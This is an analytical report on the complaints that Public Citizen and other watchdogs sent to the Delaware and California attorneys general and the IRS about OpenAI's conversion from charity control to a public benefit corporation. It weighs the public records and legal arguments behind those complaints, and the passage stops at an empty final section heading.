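# Watchdog reports and regulatory complaints against OpenAI's restructuring

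## OpenAI's charity structure and the officials who police it

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a charity, and since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit company that the charity controls. In December 2024 it announced a plan to replace that company with a more conventional one that the charity would not control. By then the consumer group Public Citizen had spent most of a year arguing that OpenAI had stopped behaving like a charity, and over the following months California nonprofits and AI watchdogs argued against the new plan. None of these groups had much prospect of taking OpenAI to court, so they wrote to officials who could act: the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

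### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) in December 2015 as a Delaware corporation without shareholders. According to its certificate of incorporation, quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. The founders "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to that purpose and ruled out using its income or assets to enrich any director, officer or other private person. Three days after filing the certificate, OpenAI (2015) publicly described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

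Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported raising $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus cloud computing credits and discounts. The nonprofit has always had its headquarters in California, where it registered to do business in January 2016 and joined the state's registry of charities in 2017. Two states supervise it because it is incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

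By 2019 the founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Most of the staff moved to the new company.

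The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million at first, then $1 billion from Microsoft.

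In November 2023, the board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees backed him, and he soon returned to the job. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, described reports that investors then began pressing OpenAI to give up its quasi-nonprofit status. They had seen that a board with no duty to them could remove the leader they had counted on.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers and hire its own staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI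 argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors would not supply that much without conventional equity. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Obsolete, that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it failed to convert by the end of 2025.

The announcement did not explicitly state that the nonprofit would lose control, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit activities. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that OpenAI evidently meant to make the nonprofit "a typical corporate foundation".

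On May 5, 2025, the board changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit, which would still become a PBC. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of the two attorneys general. Ordinary stock would replace capped returns. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, on conditions that both attorneys general had negotiated. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, owned 26% of it at closing.

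### Charitable trust and tax-exempt status

Nobody owns a charity, so nobody can sell one and keep the money. Property that a charity accepts under a charter like OpenAI's must be used for the charter's stated purpose, an arrangement lawyers call a charitable trust. The directors must manage the property for that purpose, roughly as a trustee manages a child's inheritance. The charity can still sell or exchange the property, but it must get a fair price and use the proceeds for the same purpose.

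The standard American precedents come from health care. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and it eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Many of OpenAI's critics had that kind of outcome in mind, and their main concern was valuation, meaning how much the nonprofit was giving up and whether it would get all of that value back.

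Other critics thought this was the wrong question, because a charity must also keep pursuing its purpose, and OpenAI's was to ensure that advanced AI turned out well for people in general. A former employee offered Obsolete a thought experiment: if a charity created to make nuclear technology benefit humanity had controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943, at what price should it have sold? Michael Dorff, a specialist in business law at UCLA, agreed that no sum would leave the nonprofit better placed to pursue its mission. Chan Loui regarded the plan as a change of purpose, for which OpenAI would need a court's approval. OpenAI argued that its mission depended on building the most advanced AI, which required money, and that a nonprofit with a large shareholding could do more good than one that did little besides control a company. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control,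 which weakened the argument about purpose but not the one about valuation.

The parties disagree about what the trust covers. The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners argued that it covered everything the nonprofit had in 2019, including its research and staff. OpenAI's lawyers did not concede this in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They replied that the charitable assets today consist mainly of the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit, and that nobody had diverted that stake.

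Tax-exempt status is a separate, federal matter. Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity pays no federal income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it must serve charitable purposes, keep its earnings away from insiders (a breach of this rule is called private inurement), and serve other private interests no more than incidentally. A charity that loses its exemption starts paying tax, but state law still requires it to use its property for its charitable purpose.

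A charity may own a profitable business. OpenAI's lawyers cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. Sharing a business with outside investors is legally riskier. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems*, traced OpenAI's hybrid form to health care. In 1998 the IRS began to let struggling nonprofit clinics team up with for-profit partners, as long as the nonprofit kept final control. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies cited two court decisions that took a similar position and argued that only the nonprofit's control had made the 2019 arrangement lawful. If they were right, the December 2024 plan would have removed the nonprofit control that both the charitable trust and the tax exemption depended on.

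### What the attorneys general and the IRS can do

Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice took OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, based on news reports, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. She told the company that her office needed to see the terms of any deal before it closed. The office later hired outside counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction.

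Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. He can order people to testify under oath and hand over records, and can bring proceedings under section 12591. A charity that loses such a case may have to pay the state's legal costs, and one that breaks the supervision rules can lose its registration. On December 6, 2024, one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it meant to transfer them, with answers due by January 8.

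These powers extend to charities from other states that do business in California, though the overlap with Delaware's authority left their application to OpenAI open to dispute. Courts usually let the state of incorporation govern a corporation's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners argued that California had the closer connection to the assets because OpenAI had built them up there. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while they were on cooperative terms with both attorneys general, and nobody ever had to settle it. The two offices coordinated their reviews, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains a recital that the supervision law covers the nonprofit.

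Attorneys general can set conditions on a restructuring because they have the power to sue. They can tell a charity what it must do to avoid an objection, and a charity that needs to close a deal has strong reason to agree. In October 2025 Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and Bonta promised not to object in a signed memorandum, under which disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The officials were under less time pressure than OpenAI. Chan Loui noted that California's attorney general had no deadline for a decision, whereas OpenAI had promised its investors one.

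The IRS can examine a charity's books and revoke its tax exemption. It can also charge excise taxes to insiders who take more from a charity than they give in return, without revoking the exemption. Revocation can follow from mundane failures. For example, the IRS's *Determination Letter 202409018* (2024) ended the exemption of an organisation that had not produced the records the agency asked for. The states leave federal tax exemption to the IRS. When Bonta's office turned down a request from Musk in April 2025, it treated OpenAI's tax status as a matter for the federal agency, as OpenAI pointed out in its reply to the petitioners. A group that thinks OpenAI has broken both federal tax rules and state charity rules therefore has to complain to each government separately.

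### Why the groups complain instead of suing

The law leaves enforcement of OpenAI's charitable mission almost entirely to the state. Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and when its intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, none of them has a special right to go to court. Dorff told Obsolete in April 2025 that only action by one of the attorneys general or Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could enforce the nonprofit's mission.

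Because he had given the nonprofit more than $44 million, Musk had a legal opening that the advocacy groups lacked, but it was narrow. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial and called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

Musk also tried the other route open to a private person in California, asking the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name as a "relator". Bonta's office refused on April 14, 2025. One reason given in its letter, as summarised in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), was that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets for his own use, whereas a relator should normally have no personal stake. OpenAI's lawyers told the federal judge about the refusal the next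 day in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). That objection could not have applied in the same form to consumer groups and community foundations, but they would still have needed the attorney general's consent.

Anyone can still petition an attorney general by letter. OpenAI's competitor Meta did so too, urging Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion. Under California's statute, the attorney general "may" investigate, so a petition does not oblige him to open a case. Petitioners also learn little while they wait. When The Markup asked whether OpenAI had answered the December letter, Bonta's office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation.

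People who complain to the IRS learn even less about what happens to their complaint. Anyone can refer a charity to the agency, but it no longer acknowledges referrals, and the confidentiality of tax returns prevents it from giving the sender updates. According to the IRS (2008), an agent checks whether the facts support a reasonable belief that the allegation may be true, then closes the file, postpones it, passes it to a committee of career staff or sends the charity for examination. The sender cannot tell which of these happened, so years of silence from the IRS are not evidence for or against a complaint.

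Four groups produced most of the reports and complaints. Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy organisation whose co-president is Robert Weissman, was the first, sending letters to Bonta from January 2024. EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition mainly of California nonprofits and foundations. It grew out of a campaign whose leaders included Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity and Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation. The Midas Project is a small nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their public commitments. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, and it published The OpenAI Files with The Midas Project in June 2025.

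The critics disagreed about the remedy. Weissman thought that OpenAI should lose its nonprofit status, operate openly as a business, and pay a wholly separate charity in return for the change. The former employee who made the Manhattan Project analogy would have seen any such payment as compensation for giving up the only thing worth having.

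## The public records the case was built from

None of the four groups could force OpenAI to hand over documents, so they relied on its filings with state and federal agencies, lawsuits brought by others, and the company's announcements. These sources cover OpenAI's promises well but give a poor picture of who stood to profit.

### Incorporation, registration and the tax application

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state's Secretary of State. A charity's certificate includes a purpose clause, so it is about the best evidence of the charity's legal purpose on a given date, but it cannot show whether the directors kept to that purpose.

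Outsiders often find a certificate of incorporation attached to another filing. As a charity operating in California, OpenAI's nonprofit sent a registration form to the state's registry in August 2017 and attached its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015). The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners cited a copy of that form on the website of Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. The form supported their case that California's attorney general had jurisdiction, because it showed OpenAI dealing with him as a charity under his supervision.

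An organisation seeking federal tax exemption as a charity describes its purpose and planned activities to the IRS on Form 1023, which it must then let the public inspect. Mon Valley Independent's *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024) discusses the application OpenAI made in 2016, when it was a research organisation based in Mountain View. The form is evidence of what OpenAI told the IRS to get its exemption. It cannot show what the agency thought of the capped-profit company, or whether anyone there ever considered it, because OpenAI wrote the form more than two years before creating that company.

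### The annual return

Most tax-exempt organisations must also file Form 990 every year, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its free database of these returns. Charities have to show the return to the public, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury, so a statement in it carries more weight than one in a blog post, though it is still the charity's own account. OpenAI reported that an independent audit of its consolidated accounts covered the nonprofit in 2023, but answered "No" to both audit questions for 2024.

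The tax returns are most useful for following money through the nonprofit. It spent $51.5 million in 2018, $3.3 million in 2019, when the capped-profit company took over most of the staff, and $1.4 million in 2021. The drop is strong evidence that the work left the charity, which OpenAI has never denied, but it doesn't show how much the work was worth.

Some questions that the critics left open can also be answered from the returns. The petitioners wrote that it was unclear how much of the founders' $1 billion in pledges had arrived. The contributions listed by ProPublica for 2016 to 2023 add up to about $138 million, close to the $137 million in cash donations OpenAI has reported. Figures for single years need more care because a gift may be pledged in one year and received in another, as with $20 million that a donor pledged in 2017 and the nonprofit received in 2018.

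The returns are less helpful on private inurement than they look. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit denied any "excess benefit transaction", the kind of insider deal that the IRS can tax, and any significant diversion of its assets. These are the conclusions of the organisation under suspicion, and outsiders cannot check them. The pay figures are more concrete. All eight outside directors received between $53,494 and $143,702 from related organisations in 2024, whereas no outside director had received any such money in 2023.

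Shares in future profits are harder to trace. In its 2024 return, OpenAI disclosed that three of its listed directors, officers and former directors held "profits interests", a form of equity, in a related organisation. Under the form's instructions, filers must name such people and give the amounts. OpenAI named nobody, and the only value it gave was $0, the liquidation value on the day of the grant, which doesn't show what the equity might be worth.

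Form 990 also comes out months after the year it covers. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 on November 13, 2024, and the one for 2024 on November 17, 2025, almost three weeks after the restructuring closed. Groups writing to regulators in the spring of 2025 had nothing more recent than the 2023 figures.

### Court filings and OpenAI's posts

Most court filings are public, but their value as evidence depends on who wrote them and why. The petitioners took the wording of OpenAI's 2020 certificate from a brief that Delaware's attorney general filed in Musk's lawsuit in December 2024, which is a reliable source because a state official was quoting a corporate charter. They also cited Musk's complaint for its list of a dozen or more companies and funds entangled with OpenAI, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. The nonprofit listed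 six related entities in its 2023 return. The two counts may not conflict, because Musk's list included start-up funds, but the return was the safer source and the petitioners had access to it.

Lawsuits can also make private documents public, as Musk's did with the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of quoting selectively from the journal. It also compared a line from his filing, in which he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", with a longer passage of his 2017 remarks about moving to a "B-corp" or "C-corp", two kinds of for-profit company. OpenAI was also a party to the case and chose its own excerpts, so readers need the full documents to judge what either side's quotations meant.

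OpenAI's announcements are the easiest records to find. They are good evidence against the company, since it can hardly dispute its own description of its plans, but they were not made under oath and so carry less weight in its favor. Almost everything the petitioners knew first-hand about the profit cap came from the 2019 post that introduced it. OpenAI gave the multiple for first-round investors in that post, and the petitioners cited no official figure for later rounds.

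### How OpenAI reworded its purpose

Critics have emphasized two wording changes, one in the certificate and one in the tax returns. The change to the certificate matters more legally because the certificate governs what the nonprofit may do with its property.

In 2015 the founders wrote that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open-source software is to publish its code for anyone to use and modify. The 2020 amendment, as quoted by the San Francisco Foundation, gave the nonprofit a new specific purpose, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The amendment also replaced the promise to open-source technology with a promise to "seek to distribute" it for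 the public benefit, still only "when applicable".

The two versions of OpenAI's stated legal purpose prove that it removed open source about a year after it began raising money from investors. They do not prove that OpenAI had broken a firm commitment, since "seek to" and "when applicable" had always left the directors a good deal of room. They also do not prove why OpenAI made the change. The petitioners asserted that it did so to maximise profits, but the documents they cited for this were the same two versions, and they conceded that open-source AI raises real concerns. The petition also addressed the separate question of whether OpenAI could lawfully apply the new purpose to money given under the old one.

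The specific purpose OpenAI stated in 2015, as the petitioners quoted it, did not mention safety. OpenAI added the word "safely" in the 2020 amendment, but only in a list of things the nonprofit "may" do, such as supporting efforts to develop the technology safely. The common assumption that OpenAI began as a charity for safe AI therefore depends on its other statements, including its first tax returns, where it wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology".

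The second change is to the short mission description that charities give on Form 990. For 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it aimed to deploy safe AI responsibly and spread the benefits widely. For 2024, OpenAI shortened the description to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

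Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued in the school's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reported the company's explanation that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity.

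The returns do not support a claim as strong as Ebrahim's. The 2024 sentence has the same wording as the opening of the 2020 purpose clause, so OpenAI was aligning its summary with a legal purpose it had adopted four years earlier. In the programme descriptions further down the same return, OpenAI still wrote of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" and described the Safety and Security Committee it had set up in May 2024. The new sentence shows that OpenAI chose to leave safety out of the one line most people will read, but showing that safety mattered less inside the company would require evidence of how it behaved.

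Ebrahim's stronger point is that people would find it hard to hold the boards of the nonprofit and the PBC accountable for safety if neither mission explicitly mentions it. The purpose clause helps only partly, because a charity that "may" support safe development has not promised to do so.

The deletion of the phrase about financial return may be more telling in a dispute about charity and profit. OpenAI had used the phrase since its first week and repeated it in its tax returns from 2016 onwards. By the time Altman signed the version without it, OpenAI had replaced capped returns with ordinary stock. The deletion removed wording that critics could have quoted against the new structure, though it did not cause the change in structure.

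Gioino's news article on the rewording conflicts in two places with its own list of mission statements. Gioino reported that every previous filing had included the word "safely", but in the list it appears only for 2022 and 2023. Earlier versions referred to "safe" AI technology instead. The headline also refers to six changes, but the list has six versions, which makes five changes.

### What outsiders could not see

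Charities must state on Form 990 whether they share their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements with the public. In Schedule O, the part of the return for written explanations, OpenAI wrote "Documents available upon request" for 2018 and 2021. For 2023 and 2024, it wrote "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

OpenAI withdrew an earlier offer in its return for either 2022 or 2023. The offer described a practice and was probably not an enforceable promise, and the returns do not show whether OpenAI ever turned a request down. In practice, the withdrawal limited outsiders to the papers that the law makes public, such as Forms 990 and 1023, which leave out most of the financial information the critics wanted.

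One gap in the records was the size of the nonprofit's stake in the business. Form 990 has columns for a charity's percentage ownership of each related partnership and its share of the partnership's income and assets. OpenAI left them blank for the three partnerships it listed. In a note, it said the nonprofit held "a small investment interest" plus the right to all profits above the investors' caps. The petitioners complained in April 2025 that they could not tell what the stake was, whether anyone had assessed it objectively, or whether the deals that diluted it had been negotiated at arm's length.

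The value of the nonprofit's stake, which was central to the dispute, was also hard to find. At the end of 2024, the nonprofit's balance sheet listed total assets of $14.7 million, about 96% of it cash, and no value for investments. Three months later, investors valued the business it controlled at $300 billion.

The capped-profit company's operating agreement and its contracts with investors were private too. OpenAI told the IRS in its returns that it required its subsidiaries' governing documents to put charitable purposes ahead of maximising profit. The claim mattered because it was part of OpenAI's case for keeping its exemption, but outsiders could not read the clauses to judge how strong they were. OpenAI also withheld the results of a law firm's investigation into the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023.

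The IRS refused to release the records behind the lobbying totals in OpenAI's returns, including $293,166 for 2023. A reporter had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (Wiggers, 2024, *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*). According to his appeal, the agency relied on the confidentiality rule in section 6103 of the tax code, and in an earlier case it had pointed to the forms for ordering copies of a charity's public filings. An outsider can therefore get the return but not the supporting records.

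### How good the groups' sources were

The April 2025 petition contains both the strongest and the weakest sourcing in the dispute. It cites the certificate, the tax application and the company's own posts for OpenAI's charitable commitments. Its figure of almost $50 million in donations and grants for 2018 is correct and comes from that year's tax return.

The San Francisco Foundation and its allies gave a much weaker account of Microsoft's investment. They cited a Reddit post for the $2 billion invested in 2021 and the $10 billion in 2022. They also stated that Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% up to a cap of apparently $92 billion, with 2% for the nonprofit. Their sources for these terms were articles from Motley Fool, a stock-tip site, and Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, neither of which was a party to the contracts.

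The figures may still have been right. OpenAI's description of a "small investment interest" is consistent with a 2% share but does not confirm it. The petitioners acknowledged in the body of the petition that the terms were "not entirely public", but in the summary they stated the percentages as fact, without a source or caveat. They used those percentages to argue that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status, a claim that needed better evidence than they had.

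Some of the weak sourcing was avoidable. The petitioners cited a trade website for OpenAI's founding goal even though they had the founding documents, and a blog's charts for the corporate structure even though the tax returns listed the main entities. For the profit shares, outsiders had to rely on second-hand reports because the contracts were private. A petition only has to give an official a reason to investigate, and Bonta had the power to demand the original documents.

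## Public Citizen's letters to the attorneys general

Robert Weissman wrote six letters about OpenAI on Public Citizen's behalf. He sent the first four to Bonta on January 9, March 5, June 6 and September 30, 2024. He sent the fifth to both Bonta and Jennings on December 17, 2024. The sixth, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, also went to both, and Public Citizen posted it on September 12, 2025. A footnote in it gives the dates of the first five. Weissman's main conclusion, that OpenAI's nonprofit had stopped acting as a charity and the state should dissolve it, barely changed over those 20 months.

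### The failed dismissal of Altman

The first letter came about seven weeks after Altman returned as chief executive. In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, Weissman described the episode as a fight between the charity and its for-profit subsidiary. He argued that the subsidiary won, even though the law and OpenAI's own structure put the charity in charge.

His evidence came from press reports and public statements. Investors had pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and the entire staff. The employees who threatened to resign stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at $86 billion. After Altman came back, directors who had voted against him left, and Microsoft gained an observer's seat on the board. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, had explained publicly that the board acted to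 protect its ability to supervise the company.

Weissman slightly overstated the purge, since one director who had voted to remove Altman, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. The law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) noted this in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, published the day before the letter, but they shared his main suspicion. They found that the nonprofit had carefully kept control of every part of the business on paper, but that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge in practice.

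Weissman asked Bonta to investigate and, if the facts warranted it, to seek dissolution and move the assets to foundations working on AI ethics and safety. He relied on section 6510 of the California Corporations Code, under which the attorney general can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Public Citizen's accompanying press release, *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status*, claimed that California law would "require" him to do this if profit had taken over, although the letter described only a power to sue.

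Jurisdiction was a bigger problem because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and generally only the state that chartered a corporation can dissolve it. California could protect the assets, but it was probably the wrong state to ask for dissolution. Public Citizen did not address a letter to Delaware until that December. That letter cited a Delaware statute on revoking corporate charters and omitted section 6510.

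### What the board had not been told

Public Citizen sent the March letter a few days after Musk first sued OpenAI. The nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has achieved AGI. Drawing on Musk's complaint, Public Citizen (2024) argued that the new directors, who had more business experience than technical knowledge, might be slow to make that finding because Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. Weissman also pointed to a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name but belonged to Altman, which he took as a sign that the nonprofit was not running the network of companies around it.

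He concluded that better directors would not solve the problem. He wrote that any future board would be influenced by the November "purge" and the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft.

By June, Weissman had stronger evidence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term safety, had resigned in May. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Weissman (2024), in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, quoted Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also cited OpenAI's plan to release Voice Mode, a version of ChatGPT that speaks in a convincingly human voice, although Google had decided against such voices for its own assistant. He conceded that this proved nothing by itself.

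Toner had said on a podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Weissman inferred that managers probably feared the board would delay the product. He had no direct evidence of this, and managers may not have expected the release to matter much.

Toner's account is still the best evidence in the six letters, because she was on the board and what she describes concerns whether the directors could supervise the company. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of Weissman's case, because he later cited the board that sat before November 2023 as a model of a true nonprofit board at OpenAI. If that board learned of the company's most important product from social media, its control was weak long before it tried to fire Altman.

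The relevance of the safety evidence also depended on how far the nonprofit's purpose concerned safety. Weissman called long-term safety a central pillar of OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, but the legal purpose clause mentions safety only in stating that the nonprofit "may" support efforts to distribute the technology safely. Jennings later took a view closer to Weissman's when the Delaware Department of Justice made the PBC's use of the Charter's principles a condition of the restructuring.

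### A price for control

In late September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Five days later, in Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, Weissman turned to what the charity was owed.

The nonprofit had reported assets of only about $18.5 million, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much of the business it owned. Weissman therefore priced its right to run the business. Buyers of companies usually pay extra for control, and he put this "control premium" at 20% to 30% of a company's value, or sometimes more. Investors were about to value OpenAI at $150 billion:

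20% × $150 billion = $30 billion

He treated this as a minimum for two reasons. The new controllers would be free to run OpenAI for profit, which should make control worth more than in an ordinary takeover. The nonprofit would also deserve separate payment for losing its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

The $30 billion is a reasonable starting estimate, but it is uncertain. Analysts normally add a control premium to a company's price before the takeover. Weissman cited a report that the new investment depended on OpenAI's dropping the profit cap, so the $150 billion may already have included part of what investors would gain from the conversion. If it included the whole premium, the earlier price was $125 billion and the premium was $25 billion rather than $30 billion. The value of the lost profit cap could easily exceed that difference, but Weissman did not estimate it.

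The same letter contained Public Citizen's only detailed plan for controlling the technology itself. OpenAI would pay for an independent expert board, which would define AGI and report to California's attorney general on how close the company was to building it. Weissman saw a strong case for giving any AGI to the State of California. At a minimum, he wanted OpenAI to license it free of charge to the state and federal governments, which could sublicense it to users able to guarantee safety. He admitted the idea was "unorthodox and complicated" and did not renew it in the later letters.

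### Who should receive the money

By December 2024, press reports suggested that the nonprofit would survive the conversion and receive the payment. Weissman objected in Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, which he sent ten days before OpenAI published its plan. He told a radio interviewer in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025) that OpenAI would in effect be "paying themselves".

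Weissman argued that the nonprofit could not bargain at arm's length with a company whose chief executive sat on the nonprofit's board. Bloomberg had reported that Altman might receive 7% of the new company, worth roughly $10 billion. Altman reportedly denied this, but the board's chair, Bret Taylor, confirmed that directors had discussed giving him equity and whether it would help "the company and our mission". Weissman objected to the phrase because a charity's directors owe their loyalty to the mission alone. He also noted that OpenAI had reportedly promised investors an end to nonprofit control within two years. He reasoned that the nonprofit must have agreed to that, and so had given up its leverage before the price was settled. He added that an outside valuer would not help if the conflicted parties did the hiring.

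OpenAI was short of cash, so the nonprofit would almost certainly receive the $30 billion as stock, about 20% of the company. This would prolong the conflict, because the nonprofit would then have to negotiate voting rights and resale limits, again with people it could not treat as opponents.

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, Public Citizen dismissed the new plan as the status quo "with some changes around the margins". Weissman still wanted the company to buy its independence and the money to go to a new charity. He now thought the price was approaching $100 billion.

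*Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced on September 11 that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. Public Citizen sent its sixth letter the next day. In it, Weissman cited new evidence, including that OpenAI had gone from supporting AI regulation to asking the federal government to override state rules. He also cited a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, each of which had followed long use of ChatGPT. Bonta and Jennings had raised both cases with OpenAI a week earlier.

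He asked the attorneys general to reject the plan, dissolve the nonprofit and give both its shares and its control of the company to new charities. If they would not dissolve it, he wanted them to at least send the shares elsewhere. He warned that a nonprofit that controlled the company and was probably its largest shareholder would shield OpenAI's managers from everyone else. This complaint makes sense on his premises, though it is odd from a group worried about the profit motive. If the charity never uses its power, managers answer neither to it nor to the other shareholders.

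By then OpenAI was offering more than Weissman's own May estimate for a full buyout, and the nonprofit would also keep control. He replied that the right measure was the difference between OpenAI's $500 billion valuation and its value with the profit cap still in place. That is a better method than using a standard percentage, but he had no estimate of the capped value.

### Whether the argument for dissolution holds

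Weissman's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A charity must pursue its stated purpose, and the state may dissolve one that does not.
2. Since November 2023 the for-profit side has controlled OpenAI's nonprofit, so the nonprofit no longer pursues its purpose.
3. Charitable property stays charitable when a charity closes. Weissman cited a 1953 decision of the California Supreme Court and the health-care conversions of the 1990s.
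4. The property includes control of the company and the right to profits above the caps, so its value runs to billions of dollars.
5. Directors who serve the company's interests cannot be trusted to negotiate the price or spend the proceeds, so new charities should receive them.

Weissman's argument depends mostly on the second step, and one boardroom defeat is weak evidence for it. The directors used their legal power to fire Altman, then found that the staff might leave with him. A board devoted entirely to the mission could have taken him back because control of an empty company would benefit nobody. The defeat does show that employees and investors could seriously harm the company if the board used its power. But showing that the directors had stopped trying to use it requires evidence of what they did afterwards, and Weissman could see little of that from outside. A nonprofit board might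 have approved many of his later examples, such as Voice Mode and the lobbying, in good faith.

Public Citizen also had to argue that the nonprofit's control was meaningless in practice but worth at least $30 billion. Both claims can be true if the legal right to control is valuable but the directors won't use it. But that would be a reason to replace them, a remedy Weissman had ruled out in March 2024 because any new board would face the same threats.

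The effects of dissolution would have depended on which version Bonta and Jennings adopted. Until mid-2025, Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to pay to leave the nonprofit's control entirely. Weissman told Marketplace that the new foundations could fund safety research, public access and campaigns against OpenAI's market power. But no charity would have had the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Critics who cared most about that power wanted the nonprofit to keep control. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, opposed any transfer of control over AGI from the charity to a for-profit company.

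The September 2025 version answered this objection by giving the new charities control too. Weissman did not explain who would choose their directors, how several charities would run one company together, or why staff and investors who had beaten one board could not beat its successors. The new charities also might not have had the same mission. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, explains that federal law requires only that a dissolved charity's assets go to another charity or to a government for public purposes. Whether the assets must serve OpenAI's purpose depends on state law and on any restrictions attached to them.

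The fifth step is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the second. Whatever happened in November 2023, a foundation that holds most of its wealth in OpenAI stock and shares most of its directors with the company has little reason to fund work that would hurt OpenAI. Public Citizen's fallback request would have dealt with this problem without dissolving anything.

### How OpenAI and the attorneys general responded

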